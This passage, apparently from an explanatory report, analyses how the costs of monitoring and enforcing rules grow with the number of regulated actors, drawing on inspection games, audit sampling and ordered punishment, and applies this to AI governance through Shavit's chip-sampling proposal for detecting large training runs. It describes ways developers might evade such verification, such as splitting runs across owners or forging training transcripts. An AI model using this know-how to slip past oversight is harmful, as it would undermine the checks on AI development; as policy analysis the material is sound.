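# Monitoring and Enforcement Whose Costs Grow Slowly with the Number of Actors

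## Why enforcement costs grow with the number of actors

Any rule that some people would rather break needs monitoring, to find out who complies, and enforcement, to stop or punish those who do not. Both take money and staff, and the amount depends on the number of actors, meaning the persons, firms or accounts that are subject to the rule and could break it. An authority that inspects ten firms once a year, at $50,000 a visit, spends $500,000 a year. If the industry grows to ten thousand firms, annual inspections cost $500 million and require a thousand times as many inspectors. Few legislatures would pay for that. More likely, the budget grows a little and firms learn that visits have become rare.

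The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices, had $4.6 billion for medical product safety in its 2024 budget. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, reports that this part of the agency's work covers around 30,000 products and 40,000 production and development facilities. That comes to about $115,000 per facility. How much enforcement costs rise as an industry expands depends on the marginal cost, which is the cost of overseeing one more actor. The average is a poor guide to this, because the agency would need laboratories, databases and lawyers even if it oversaw a tenth as many facilities.

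### The parts of the cost

Let N be the number of actors and C(N) the yearly cost of monitoring and enforcement. The cost has four parts:

C(N) = F + aN + bV(N) + R(N)

F is the fixed cost of the system, which includes drafting the rule, building a register and running a laboratory. It is the same for ten registered firms as for ten thousand.

The second term, aN, is the cost of routine work. The authority spends an average of a on each actor, guilty or not. This covers registration, review of the actor's reports and its share of inspections. Total cost rises in proportion to N if this term dominates, but hardly changes with N if F does.

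V(N) is the number of violations that the authority investigates and punishes, and b is the cost of taking one from first suspicion to penalty. b can be much larger than a. In 1937, an American drug company shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine that contained a toxic solvent. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover what was left, and more than 100 people died. The law did not yet require companies to prove that a new drug was safe, so this was more a disaster than a violation, but it illustrates how much of an agency's staff one case can occupy.

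R(N) is the cost of re-entry, which the authority incurs when it has to recognise and remove banned actors who return under a new name, company or account. If a share r of banned actors returns after each ban and the authority catches them every time, one original violator produces an average of 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) cases. That is two cases if half return and ten if nine in ten return. Where a new identity costs almost nothing, R can become the largest item in the sum.

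V is the hardest term to predict because it depends on enforcement itself. Suppose the authority keeps the same staff while N grows tenfold. Each actor's chance of being checked falls to a tenth of what it was, so V rises both because there are more actors and because a larger share of them finds the risk worth taking. *Certified Safe* says that more firms mean less reliable scrutiny of each project and that evasion is more likely when the risk of detection is low. The term bV can therefore grow faster than N, and enforcement may collapse once there are more violators than the authority can handle. But if monitoring is good enough to keep V near zero, even a very large b adds little to the total cost. A finance ministry that cuts inspectors because it sees few violations may therefore cause violations to rise, since the inspectors may have been what kept them low.

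The formula does not specify who pays. Slightly more than half of the FDA's medical product safety budget, $2.4 billion, comes from fees that the agency charges to the companies it regulates, so counting only tax money would miss about half the cost. Costs can also move to gatekeepers, private firms at a narrow point in the supply chain that the law requires to check or refuse their customers. When a law tells banks to verify who their customers are, the state's routine cost per actor falls and the banks' cost rises. Compliant users also bear burdens such as paperwork, mistaken refusals and delay; the clinical trials for a new drug can take as long as a decade. Moving a cost may still reduce it, since a bank that already holds a customer's records can probably check them more cheaply than an inspector could. But a design whose cost to the state barely grows with N may only have shifted the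 growth to others.

### When breaking the rule does not pay

How much checking an authority needs depends on what it can do to those it catches. The economist Gary Becker set out the logic in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). If p is the probability that a violator is caught and punished, S the penalty and g the gain from the violation, then breaking the rule does not pay when

p × S > g

This is the deterrence condition. For example, a hypothetical regulator pays $50,000 per inspection and can collect a penalty of at most $20 million from a violator who gains $1 million. The condition holds when p, the chance of catching a violator, is above 5%, since 5% of $20 million is $1 million. The regulator can therefore deter violations without catching most violators, as long as the average violator expects a loss.

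Because p and S multiply, Becker concluded that an authority can save by checking less and fining more. Catching people uses up real resources, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. If the invented regulator could collect $200 million, a probability just above 0.5% would be enough. This is attractive when N is growing, because a higher statutory penalty applies to every new actor at no extra cost. But Becker cautioned that people with experience of the courts commonly held that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. If so, doubling the fine would not make up for halving the probability of catching people.

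A harder limit is that violators cannot pay more than they have. The S in the condition is therefore the amount the authority can collect, even if the statute sets a higher fine.

| Collectable penalty | Chance of punishment needed to deter a $1 million gain |
|---|---|
| $200 million | above 0.5% |
| $20 million | above 5% |
| $2 million | above 50% |
| $1 million or less | no probability is high enough |

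This limit matters more as *N* grows, because newcomers to an industry are often smaller than the firms already there. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, expect this for AI, as cheaper training brings less well-resourced developers, such as start-ups and academics, within a regulator's scope. If the gain from a violation shrinks along with the actor's wealth, the required frequency of checks changes little. If it does not, the newcomers need more frequent checks than the larger firms did, and *a* rises along with *N*.

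Penalties other than fines raise the limit somewhat. *Certified Safe* argues that a firm that depends on future approvals has strong reason to comply, because a regulator that has caught it once may treat its next applications more strictly. The report suggests that Boeing may have attempted evasion in certifying the 737 MAX because an aircraft maker needs new approvals less often. Exclusion from a market deters a firm with a reputation and future business there, but it is a small penalty for a shell company that can register again the following week. Easy re-entry therefore weakens deterrence as well as raising enforcement costs.

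The probability p is also easy to overstate, because a check counts only if it finds the violation and a penalty follows. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, so doubling the number of those tests would have doubled their cost but barely changed p. The company gave regulators false or incomplete explanations for the discrepancies between laboratory and road emissions until August 2015, when an employee defied instructions and told them about the devices.

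### Two kinds of harm

Some actors will always break the rules despite deterrence because they are reckless or misinformed, gain unusually much from violations, or want something other than money. Whether an authority can tolerate these violations depends on the harm they cause.

Many harms add up gradually. One overloaded lorry wears a road slightly, but thousands cause serious damage. If 1% of hauliers break the weight limit, the rule still prevents most of the damage. For such harms, the authority can aim for a low rate of violation, and the acceptable rate does not depend much on the number of actors.

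With other harms, a single violator can do all the damage. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, gives the example of nuclear weapons, whose risks would be far harder to contain if the weapons were easier to develop or more widely available. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts what he calls catastrophically dangerous AI models in this class, including models that could help to build one. Punishing a developer who has trained such a model does not undo the training. It is also hard to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone, because a model is a file that people can copy, and even the largest openly available ones take up only about a terabyte.

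This second kind of harm becomes much harder to prevent as the number of actors grows. If each of N actors independently violates with probability q in a given year, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Suppose q is one in a thousand, which most regulators would consider a great success. The chance of at least one violation is then about 1% with ten actors, but above 99.99% with ten thousand. To bring it back to 1%, the authority would have to reduce q to about one in a million. Actors are not really independent, and the figures are only illustrative, but the tolerable violation rate shrinks roughly in proportion as N grows.

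Which designs can work therefore depends on the kind of harm. Random inspection backed by penalties suits the overloaded lorries, where some violations can be tolerated, because it keeps the rate down at moderate cost. Where even one violator is too many, the authority has to remove the means of violating or keep N small. Barnett's plan does this by gathering all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and tracking the production of new chips. He concedes that such measures are less useful to a government that accepts considerably lower assurance. People disagree about which AI models, if any, call for this stricter approach. A single model can raise both problems, since the harm from its use in email scams adds up case by case, while even one use to make a biological weapon would be too many.

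### Why the question arises for AI

So far, few organisations have trained the largest AI models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic operations used to measure the size of a training run). These models came from about a dozen developers, and Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models had reached the same threshold. Kembery considers the small number of developers an advantage for regulators, because expensive data centres limit how many frontier developers there are to oversee.

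Two trends bring more developers within reach of a given capability. Chips deliver more computation per dollar, so more firms can afford a training run of a given size. Better algorithms also reach the same capability with less computation, and Barnett cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that a model which cost over $150 million to train in 2024 would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. A single data-centre chip sold for about $30,000 at the time, so a rule with a compute threshold would end up covering anyone with a few chips, unless the regulator raised the threshold and let equally capable models through.

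Small developers may not gain as much, or as quickly, as projected. The measurements are rough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for later models that match an earlier one's capability with less compute, and fits a trend line to as few as three of them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the measured gains depend strongly on the scale of compute, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise treats progress to date as largely biased towards big training runs. If that is right, a start-up with a small cluster gains less from a new algorithm than a large laboratory does, and the dramatic cost projections overstate how fast costs will fall for the small developers who would add to the number of actors.

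Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. They projected the world's total AI compute forward at about 4.1 times a year and divided it among models of different sizes in the pattern of 2017 to 2023. They expect the count to rise from roughly 30 in April 2025 to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165 and each year adding more models than the last. One firm may release several models, so the number of actors should grow more slowly. If a rule instead covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year.

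An actor may not need to train a model, though, because anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public. The best of these are only months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that they had trailed by an average of four months since January, or six months if catching up means scoring strictly higher than the closed model. The true gap may be wider, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best systems. For hacking and other cyber tasks, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at 4 to 7 months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months in its earlier measurements. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a later estimate of 6 to 7 months in October 2026.

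Releasing a model's weights changes which actors N counts. Before release, a rule about who may use a capability can work through the handful of companies that host it. By Epoch AI's figure, this period lasts about four months. After release, the rule has to reach everyone who owns or rents a few suitable chips. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a single cluster of a few chips.

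## Random inspection and how many inspections are enough

Inspections make up much of the routine cost that rises with the number of actors. An authority can limit this cost by inspecting a random sample, whose size depends on the authority's goal. A few hundred inspections can reveal that violations are common, however many actors there are. Finding a lone violator takes nearly as many inspections as there are actors. Deterring violations requires inspecting a fixed share of actors each year, though the share can be small.

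### How large a sample finds a violator

Suppose that d of N actors violate a rule and that an inspector visits n actors at random. Let β be the probability that the inspector misses all d violators. One violator escapes with probability 1 − n/N. If it does, all n visits fall among the other N − 1 actors, so the next violator escapes with probability 1 − n/(N − 1). The same step repeats for each violator, and the product of the d factors is β. The denominators run from N down to N − (d − 1), and their average is N − (d − 1)/2. Putting the average in place of each denominator turns the product into a single power, and solving for n gives

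n ≈ (N − (d − 1)/2) × (1 − β^(1/d))

Aslam, Popa and Rivest derived this formula in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit* for election officials who have only a pocket calculator. They proved that it never gives too small a sample and that, for miss probabilities down to 0.25%, the sample is at most three larger than the exact answer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, also uses an approximate formula. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* finds that the agency's samples are at most three items larger than necessary.

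The authority can allow each violator a β^(1/d) chance of escape, so the sample has to cover the remaining share of the actors. If β is 5%, a lone violator may escape only 5% of the time, so the inspector has to visit 95% of all actors. Ten violators may each escape 74% of the time, because the chance that all ten escape is still only about 5%, so a sample of 26% is enough. With a hundred violators, the sample can be as small as 3%.

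| Number of actors | Inspections if 1% violate | Inspections if ten violate | Inspections if one violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 258 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2,588 | 9,500 |
| 100,000 | 298 | 25,886 | 95,000 |

If each inspection costs $50,000, the cost of looking for a 1% violation rate rises only from $12.9 million with 1,000 actors to $14.7 million with 10,000. The cost of looking for a single violator grows in proportion to the number of actors, from $47.5 million with 1,000 to $475 million with 10,000.

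The 1% column levels off just below 300. Aslam and colleagues explain this with the "Rule of Three": a sample expected to contain three violators has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. If 1% of actors are violators, that sample is 300 actors. Aslam and colleagues compare sampling to taking a handful of well-mixed sand with a few black grains in it. The handful is as likely to include a black grain whether it comes from a cup or a beach.

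The authority therefore has to decide how many violators matter, which depends on the harm it is trying to prevent. In an election audit, it is the number of precincts that someone would have to corrupt to change the winner. Aslam and colleagues assume that a cheat would not dare to alter more than 20% of the votes in any precinct. Overturning a 1% margin in a county with 400 precincts would then take ten corrupt precincts, and officials would need to recount 103 precincts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. In a state with 10,000 precincts and the same margin, they would need to recount only about 118. For the IAEA, it is the number of items a state would have to tamper with to obtain roughly enough material for one bomb. That number stays the same as the nuclear industry grows, so the agency's samples have to grow with the industry.

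Legislators often prefer a fixed percentage. California, for instance, required a recount of 1% of precincts. In the county with 400 precincts, that means recounting four, which would find at least one of the ten corrupt precincts only about 10% of the time. In the state with 10,000 precincts, a 1% recount would find a corrupt precinct about 92% of the time. Fixed percentages tend to give small populations too few inspections and very large ones more than they need.

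These figures assume that every inspection of a violator finds the violation. If inspections find only half of violations, the sample has to be about twice as large, around 590 instead of 294 when 1% of 10,000 actors violate. Visiting all 10,000 actors would catch a lone violator only half the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would take about 44,000 visits, more than four rounds of the whole industry. Repeat visits help only if each has an independent chance of finding the violation, which was not true of the laboratory tests that Volkswagen had rigged.

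### Detecting violations and deterring them

A sample that reveals a problem may do little to stop it. If 100 of 10,000 firms violate, 294 random inspections will probably find only about three of them. Each firm faces a 2.9% chance of inspection, but the hypothetical regulator with the $20 million penalty needs that chance to exceed 5% to make breaking the rule unprofitable. With 100,000 firms and 298 inspections, the chance drops to 0.3%, although the sample is just as good at revealing a 1% violation rate.

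To deter violations, this regulator needs just over 500 inspections a year with 10,000 firms and just over 5,000 with 100,000. The cost grows in proportion to the number of firms, but each additional firm adds about $2,500 a year instead of $50,000. If inspections miss half of the violations, the regulator has to inspect 10% of firms, doubling the cost per additional firm to about $5,000 a year.

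A regulator might save money by running the smaller sample in ordinary years and inspecting more widely after a bad result. But a firm that knows it faces a 2.9% risk until the regulator notices a problem has good reason to violate in the meantime, and it keeps the gain unless the later inspections cover earlier years. Election officials also widen an investigation when a recount turns up a discrepancy, but an election audit protects a single result, which they can still correct.

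### Why inspections must be unpredictable

Firms also respond to how an authority chooses whom to inspect. Inspection games are a branch of game theory that grew out of arms control studies in the 1960s. They model the inspector and the inspected party as players who each anticipate the other. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyzes ticket checks on public transport in Munich.

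Suppose a hypothetical transport operator charges €3 for a ticket and fines passengers €60 for travelling without one, and each check costs it €1.50. If the operator checks everyone, all passengers pay and the checks bring in no fines, so it saves money by stopping the checks. Passengers then have no reason to pay, and checks become worthwhile again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so both sides end up choosing at random. The operator checks 5% of passengers, because a 5% risk of a €60 fine costs a passenger €3 on average, the same as the ticket. Passengers dodge 2.5% of fares, because at that rate the fines collected just cover the cost of checking. Neither percentage depends on the number of passengers, so ten times as many passengers would need ten times as many checks.

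According to Avenhaus, Munich's share of checks was close to what the model recommends. Yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that the checks were not really random. Habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time, and the inspectors took too little account of how travel varies by hour and by passenger. An authority can therefore pay for the right number of inspections and still get much less deterrence than it expects.

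An announced schedule has the same defect to a greater degree. Suppose an authority can inspect a firm in only one of two periods. The firm can violate once, and it gains 1 if it escapes and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. If the authority announces the date, the firm violates in the other period and gains 1 for certain. If the authority picks the period by tossing a coin, the firm does best to wait and violate in the second period only if the inspector has already come. This happens half the time, so the firm gains 1/2 on average. The authority does better to inspect in the first period with a probability of only 1/3, which cuts the firm's expected gain to 1/3.

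The firm still profits because it can tell when the authority has used up its inspections. If the authority instead tossed a separate coin for each period, it would still make one inspection on average, but a firm visited in the first period could no longer count on avoiding inspection in the second, and its expected gain would fall to zero. Separate draws make the workload uneven for a regulator with a handful of firms, but a larger population evens it out. With 10,000 firms and a one-in-twelve chance of a visit each month, the regulator would make about 833 visits a month, and in most months the total would be within 55 of that.

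An inspector can announce the probability of an inspection while keeping the dates secret. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field and covers the case in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. In the ticket example, an operator that commits to checking slightly more than 5% of passengers earns almost the same per passenger as before, but all passengers who care only about money now pay the fare. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends this result to inspections spread over time. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the inspected party obeys the rule as long as inspections remain.

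The commitment to inspect is hard to keep. Once everyone pays, each €1.50 check looks wasted, and a new manager may be tempted to cut the inspectors. A multi-year budget or a legal minimum inspection rate would make the announcement more credible. False alarms also limit how strict an inspector should be. In Avenhaus's model of arms control, a more sensitive test catches more violations but also accuses more innocent parties, which makes compliance less attractive. The inspector does best to announce the least sensitive test that still makes compliance worthwhile.

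### Where to send the inspectors

Most authorities oversee sites that differ in size and in how much a violator can gain. Inspecting every site at the same rate wastes visits on places where few people are tempted to cheat, but the best distribution of inspections is hard to compute. *When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games* (Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone, 2024) examines how much an authority loses by using a simple method instead. In the paper's model, the authority divides a limited number of inspectors or patrols among many locations and fines the offenders they find. Users at each location decide whether the gain from cheating is worth the risk of a fine.

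Jalota and colleagues prove that computing the best plan is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. They then test greedy methods, which build a plan by repeatedly taking the step with the best immediate return. Greedy plans achieve at least half of the best possible result, and with one additional inspector they do at least as well as the best plan without that inspector. An authority can therefore avoid the planning problem by hiring one more inspector, which expands a staff of 10 by 10% and a staff of 500 by 0.2%. So the difficulty of planning should not drive up enforcement costs as an industry grows.

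In a simulation based on parking enforcement at Stanford University, the greedy methods raised income from permits by over $300,000 a year, or about 2%, compared with the existing patrols. The model assumes that users choose whether to cheat at their own location and do not move elsewhere. Drivers may have few alternatives to the car park near their office, but the result would be weaker for companies that can move their operations to a lightly inspected region. The administrator also has to know roughly how many people are tempted to cheat at each location and how much they would gain, which is easier for parking than for a new industry.

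### Shavit's proposal for sampling AI chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes random sampling to check compliance with rules on large AI training runs. A government could use it on domestic companies, and countries could use it to check each other. Inspectors would sample chips, so a new developer would add to their work only in proportion to the number of chips it owns.

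Each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would pause the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights (its trained parameters) in the chip's memory to the owner's storage. It would also compute a hash, a short fingerprint of this data, and save it where the owner cannot alter it. The timing must be random because an owner who knew it in advance could swap in harmless weights.

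The owner would also keep a transcript of every training run, with the settings, the training data in order and intermediate versions of the model. For each hash the chips have logged, the owner would have to supply a transcript that leads to the matching weights. Inspectors would test the transcript by rerunning selected segments of the training on a neutral cluster, cut off from outside networks, so that the owner's data and model stay secret. Inspectors can learn from a genuine transcript how much computation the run used, what data went into it and how the finished model performs on capability tests.

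Finally, an international body would track chips from the factory and keep a directory of their owners. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the directory and either visit them or have them shipped to a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number to make sure the owner had not secretly resold it, then read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.

How many chips do they need to inspect? Suppose that a forbidden run uses k of the M chips in the directory for a year, and that a sampled chip from the run holds a usable snapshot with probability h. Each inspection exposes the run with probability hk/M. To keep the chance of missing it at β, inspectors need a yearly total of

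n = ln β / ln(1 − hk/M)

Shavit's main example assumes one snapshot every ten days and a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. This makes h about 95%, and n is about 2.4 × M/k when the run uses a small share of the chips. Larger runs leave evidence on more chips, so catching them takes fewer samples.

| Size of the training run | Nvidia H100 chips needed to finish in a year | Yearly samples from 100,000 chips | Yearly samples from 10 million chips |
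|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3, 2020) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 412,000 | impossible with so few chips | 58 |

Inspectors need about 60 samples a year to detect a run that uses about 4% of all chips, whether the world has 100,000 chips or 10 million. If a rule covers only runs near the frontier, the cost of inspection therefore stays almost flat as the number of chips grows, provided that these runs keep using a similar share of the world's chips. But for a run of fixed size, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the total number of chips.

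A rule about a fixed capability is even harder to enforce, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach it. At the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, that computation falls to a third of its previous level each year. The run that needs 314 chips would need about 105 a year later, and the number of samples needed each year from 10 million chips would rise from 77,200 to roughly 232,000.

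Shavit considers such numbers manageable for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he calculates that inspectors would need to sample 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors; the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. A stock of 100 million such chips would require about 2,300 inspectors.

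Developers can do little to avoid detection by changing how many chips a training run uses and how long it lasts. Using fewer chips for longer makes each round of sampling less likely to include one of them, but more rounds take place during the run. Shavit finds that making a run up to a hundred times longer in this way lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Spreading the run over more chips makes detection more likely. Developers could evade detection more easily by dividing a run among several chip owners if inspectors audited only one of them, so Shavit recommends sampling the world's chips as a single stockpile, which requires more inspections.

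Sampling does not reduce other costs. Owners would lose some computing time to the snapshots and have to store transcripts for every run, of any size, that might leave a hash on a sampled chip. Each intermediate version of a model may take up terabytes. Checking the transcripts also uses computation. Shavit expects these costs to grow in proportion to total computing and notes that owners would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. So the number of inspectors may stay modest while the industry's own costs keep growing.

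The calculation also rests on assumptions that do not hold yet:

- The directory has to be nearly complete. Shavit thinks this is feasible for new chips, since fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable ones in 2023. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features.
- Dangerous models have to require large runs on specialised chips. The system does not cover small runs or the adaptation of existing models on consumer hardware.
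- Inspectors need a reliable way to recognise a forged transcript. Researchers had already found attacks on the best-known method, and Shavit leaves a secure one as an open problem.
- Chips that do other work, such as climate modelling, need an exemption until inspectors can tell the two kinds of work apart.

Where even one violation is too many, an inspection after a run ends may also come too late, because the developer may already have copied the model. Inspectors could lower the threshold to look for runs still under way, but halving it roughly doubles the number of samples needed. The guarantee also covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, since a snapshot from the permitted first part of a run doesn't show a violation.

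### Verification research since the proposal

Much of this technology was still missing two years later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), reviews the options for overseeing projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Drawing on existing research and 18 expert interviews, it reports that some security features of the kind Shavit needs are already common in AI chips because they protect against hackers. Using them to convince a rival government of compliance is much harder, because the rival may distrust the chip's supplier and owners may have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

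Baker and colleagues therefore do not rely on the chips alone. Mutually vetted devices could intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the work the owner has declared. Power meters and other sensors could help estimate how much computation a data centre has performed, and inspectors could check whether the declared runs add up to that total. Owners could fit some of these devices to existing data centres. But unlike Shavit's sample, the devices would monitor whole clusters, so the amount of equipment would probably grow with the number of data centres.

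The review outlines plausible solutions to every practical problem it identifies, but developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the components. The unfinished components include tests for forged code and training data, which Shavit's transcripts also require, and trusted clusters to run those tests on. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical measures until research makes substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews much closer to ready, although how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

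## Announcing whom to punish first when capacity is limited

Some violations are easy to find. A city knows which owners have not paid their property tax, and a speed camera records the number plate of every speeding car that passes. Punishment is then the bottleneck, because each case may need a lawyer, a hearing or the help of a bank. An authority's sanction capacity is the number of violators it can punish in a given period.

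If the capacity to punish is fixed, each additional violator lowers the risk for all the others, which encourages more actors to violate. Suppose an authority sees every violation among 1,000 actors but can punish only ten violators a year, chosen at random. An actor gains 1 by violating and loses 20 if punished. If 50 actors violate, each has a 20% chance of punishment and an expected loss of 4, which exceeds the gain. If all 1,000 violate, the chance falls to 1% and the expected loss to 0.2, which is less than the gain.

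At 200 violators, a 5% chance of losing 20 just cancels the gain from violating. Violators have reason to stop when there are fewer than that, and compliant actors have reason to start violating when there are more. The same rule, staff and penalty can therefore sustain either near-total compliance or near-total violation.

The turning point stays at 200 violators as the number of actors grows. That is 20% of 1,000 actors but only 2% of 10,000, so a single year of lax enforcement is more likely to cause mass violation in a large industry than in a small one. To rule out mass violation with random punishment, the authority must be able to punish more than 5% of all actors, which means more than 50 out of 1,000 or 500 out of 10,000.

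### How a published order removes the trap

The authority can also escape the trap with the ten sanctions it has. It ranks all 1,000 actors, publishes the list and commits to punishing violators in that order. The first ten actors face certain punishment if they violate, whatever anyone else does. They would lose 20 to gain 1, so they comply. The next ten can work this out, so they know that nobody ahead of them will use up the sanctions. They would also be punished for violating, so they comply too. The same reasoning continues down to the last actor on the list, so nobody violates and the authority doesn't have to punish anyone.

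The penalty can also be smaller than under random punishment, because punishment is certain for anyone whose turn has come. A penalty of 2 would deter a gain of 1. This helps with small firms, which cannot pay large fines.

The authority has to be able to detect violations without spending much. Actors have to keep the same identity over time, because otherwise a firm near the top of the list could re-enter under a new identity and start again at the bottom. Actors also have to believe that the authority will follow its list.

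### Kleiman and Kilmer's model

In *The dynamics of deterrence*, Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) argued that a more certain threat can reduce the amount of punishment an authority inflicts. Prieger, Kulick and Kleiman (2016) describe the model in detail in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, a paper funded by the tobacco company Altria. Players decide one after another whether to violate the rule, and each sees what the earlier players did. The authority detects every violation but can punish only one player.

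Two players can each gain 1 by violating a rule, and the authority can impose a penalty of 1.5 on only one of them. If it picks between two violators at random, each expects to lose 0.75, which is less than the gain, so both violate. If it instead announces that it will punish the first player when both violate, he would lose 1.5 for certain by violating, so he complies. The second player is then the only possible target, so he complies too. The result holds for any number of players, still with a single sanction.

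Kleiman and Kilmer then ran simulations in which players do not see what others do and have not heard of any enforcement policy. Each player starts with a guess about the probability of punishment and revises it with experience. Someone who has violated many times and been punished a fifth of the time ends up with an estimate near 20%. Under random punishment, players generally end up complying if their initial guesses are high and violating if their initial guesses are low.

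A temporary second sanction can move the players from violation to compliance, and they continue to comply after the authority withdraws it. Ranking the players has the same effect with fewer sanctions. The authority punishes those at the top of the list most, so they stop violating first, and it then turns to the next players on the list.

Temporarily adding staff could therefore lower enforcement costs permanently. But the simulated players keep complying partly because those who have stopped violating never discover that the risk of punishment has fallen. Prieger and colleagues point out that the result depends heavily on players learning only from experience and knowing nothing about the authority's limits. Companies with lawyers and trade associations would probably notice that the extra staff had left.

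Police forces have used a related approach against gang violence. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire in the mid-1990s, officials met gang members, told them which crimes would bring a concentrated response and offered them social services. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a systematic review of such programmes, stresses the importance of telling offenders about the threat directly. Prieger and colleagues cite an earlier review in which ten of eleven evaluations found a statistically significant fall in crime. Those evaluations did not assign the programme at random, and it is unclear whether police budgets stayed the same, so the reviews are weak evidence of how much of the fall came from putting the threats in order.

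### Actors whom no threat deters

The chain of reasoning weakens when some actors cannot or will not comply. They may be bankrupt, careless or committed to a cause, and punishing each of them uses up a sanction. In *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2022) calculate how far down the list the threat still deters violations. If the authority can punish a share α of all actors and a share q will violate regardless, roughly the top α/q of a large population complies, except for those who violate regardless, and everyone below violates. For example, if the authority can punish 1% of actors and 2% will violate regardless, the threat works on about the top half of the list.

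In a small population it reaches further, because actors near the middle cannot be sure that the sanctions will run out before their turn. *Rule Enforcing Through Ordering* (Sychrovsky, Desai and Loebl, 2023) calculates the exact position at which violating becomes the better choice. The paper was written with traffic fines in mind, because well over 100,000 minor offences lapse in Prague every year before officials can process them. In the example with ten sanctions and 1,000 actors, 2% of whom cannot be deterred, its formula puts the position at about rank 780. With 100 sanctions and 10,000 actors, the position is about rank 5,840, which is already closer to the halfway point.

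The table gives the sanction capacity that rules out mass violation when the gain is 1 and the penalty 20.

| Number of actors | Random punishment | Published order, all actors deterrable | Published order, 2% undeterrable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | more than 50 | 1 | about 20 |
| 10,000 | more than 500 | 1 | about 200 |
| 100,000 | more than 5,000 | 1 | about 2,000 |

A published order of punishment makes the required capacity independent of the number of actors only if every actor is deterrable. Otherwise, capacity has to grow with the number of undeterrable actors. In the example, a published order still requires less capacity than random punishment as long as no more than 5% of actors are undeterrable.

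Publishing the order can do harm where most actors already comply. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 actors cannot be deterred, that only they violate, and that the authority punishes ten violators at random. Anyone else who violated would have an almost 50% chance of being punished, so nobody else does. If the authority publishes a ranking, the 220 or so actors at the bottom learn that the sanctions will probably run out before their turn, which gives them a reason to violate.

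Actors might also agree to defeat the order together. In the original example, all 1,000 could violate, pay a total of 200 to compensate the ten whom the authority punishes, and share the remaining gain of 800. Sychrovsky and colleagues show that such a pact is unstable in their traffic queue. If the authority cannot reach everyone, the member at the back will never face punishment and saves money by refusing to contribute. If it can reach everyone, each member would do better to pay the fine. The proof assumes that members are free to leave, so a cartel that can discipline its members could still maintain the pact.

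### From the laboratory to Lima

Long chains of reasoning are also a lot to expect of people. In the example with ten sanctions, the last ten of the 1,000 actors comply only if they can follow the argument through 100 steps and trust everyone ahead of them to do the same. Laboratory studies suggest that people rarely think more than two or three steps ahead.

In a laboratory tax game, Chassang and colleagues found that ordered enforcement raised more money than random enforcement, but only when players received updates on their rank as those ahead of them paid. With these updates, a player can wait until the threat reaches him and doesn't need to predict what others will do. Some players still delayed when they gained little by paying promptly, which slowed the updates for everyone behind them.

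The same three economists then tested the idea in Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima. *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) reports an experiment with 13,432 taxpayers who had missed the first deadline of 2021 for property tax and local service charges. Garnishment, the seizure of money from a bank account, was the bottleneck. The district could garnish only about 400 accounts a month, at about 67 soles each, while it could issue almost 6,000 legal writs a month at less than 5 soles each.

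About half of the taxpayers went through the usual procedure. The district notified them in bulk, sent writs to most of them, waited, and then garnished some accounts, mainly those of people with large debts. It did not announce whom it would pursue first.

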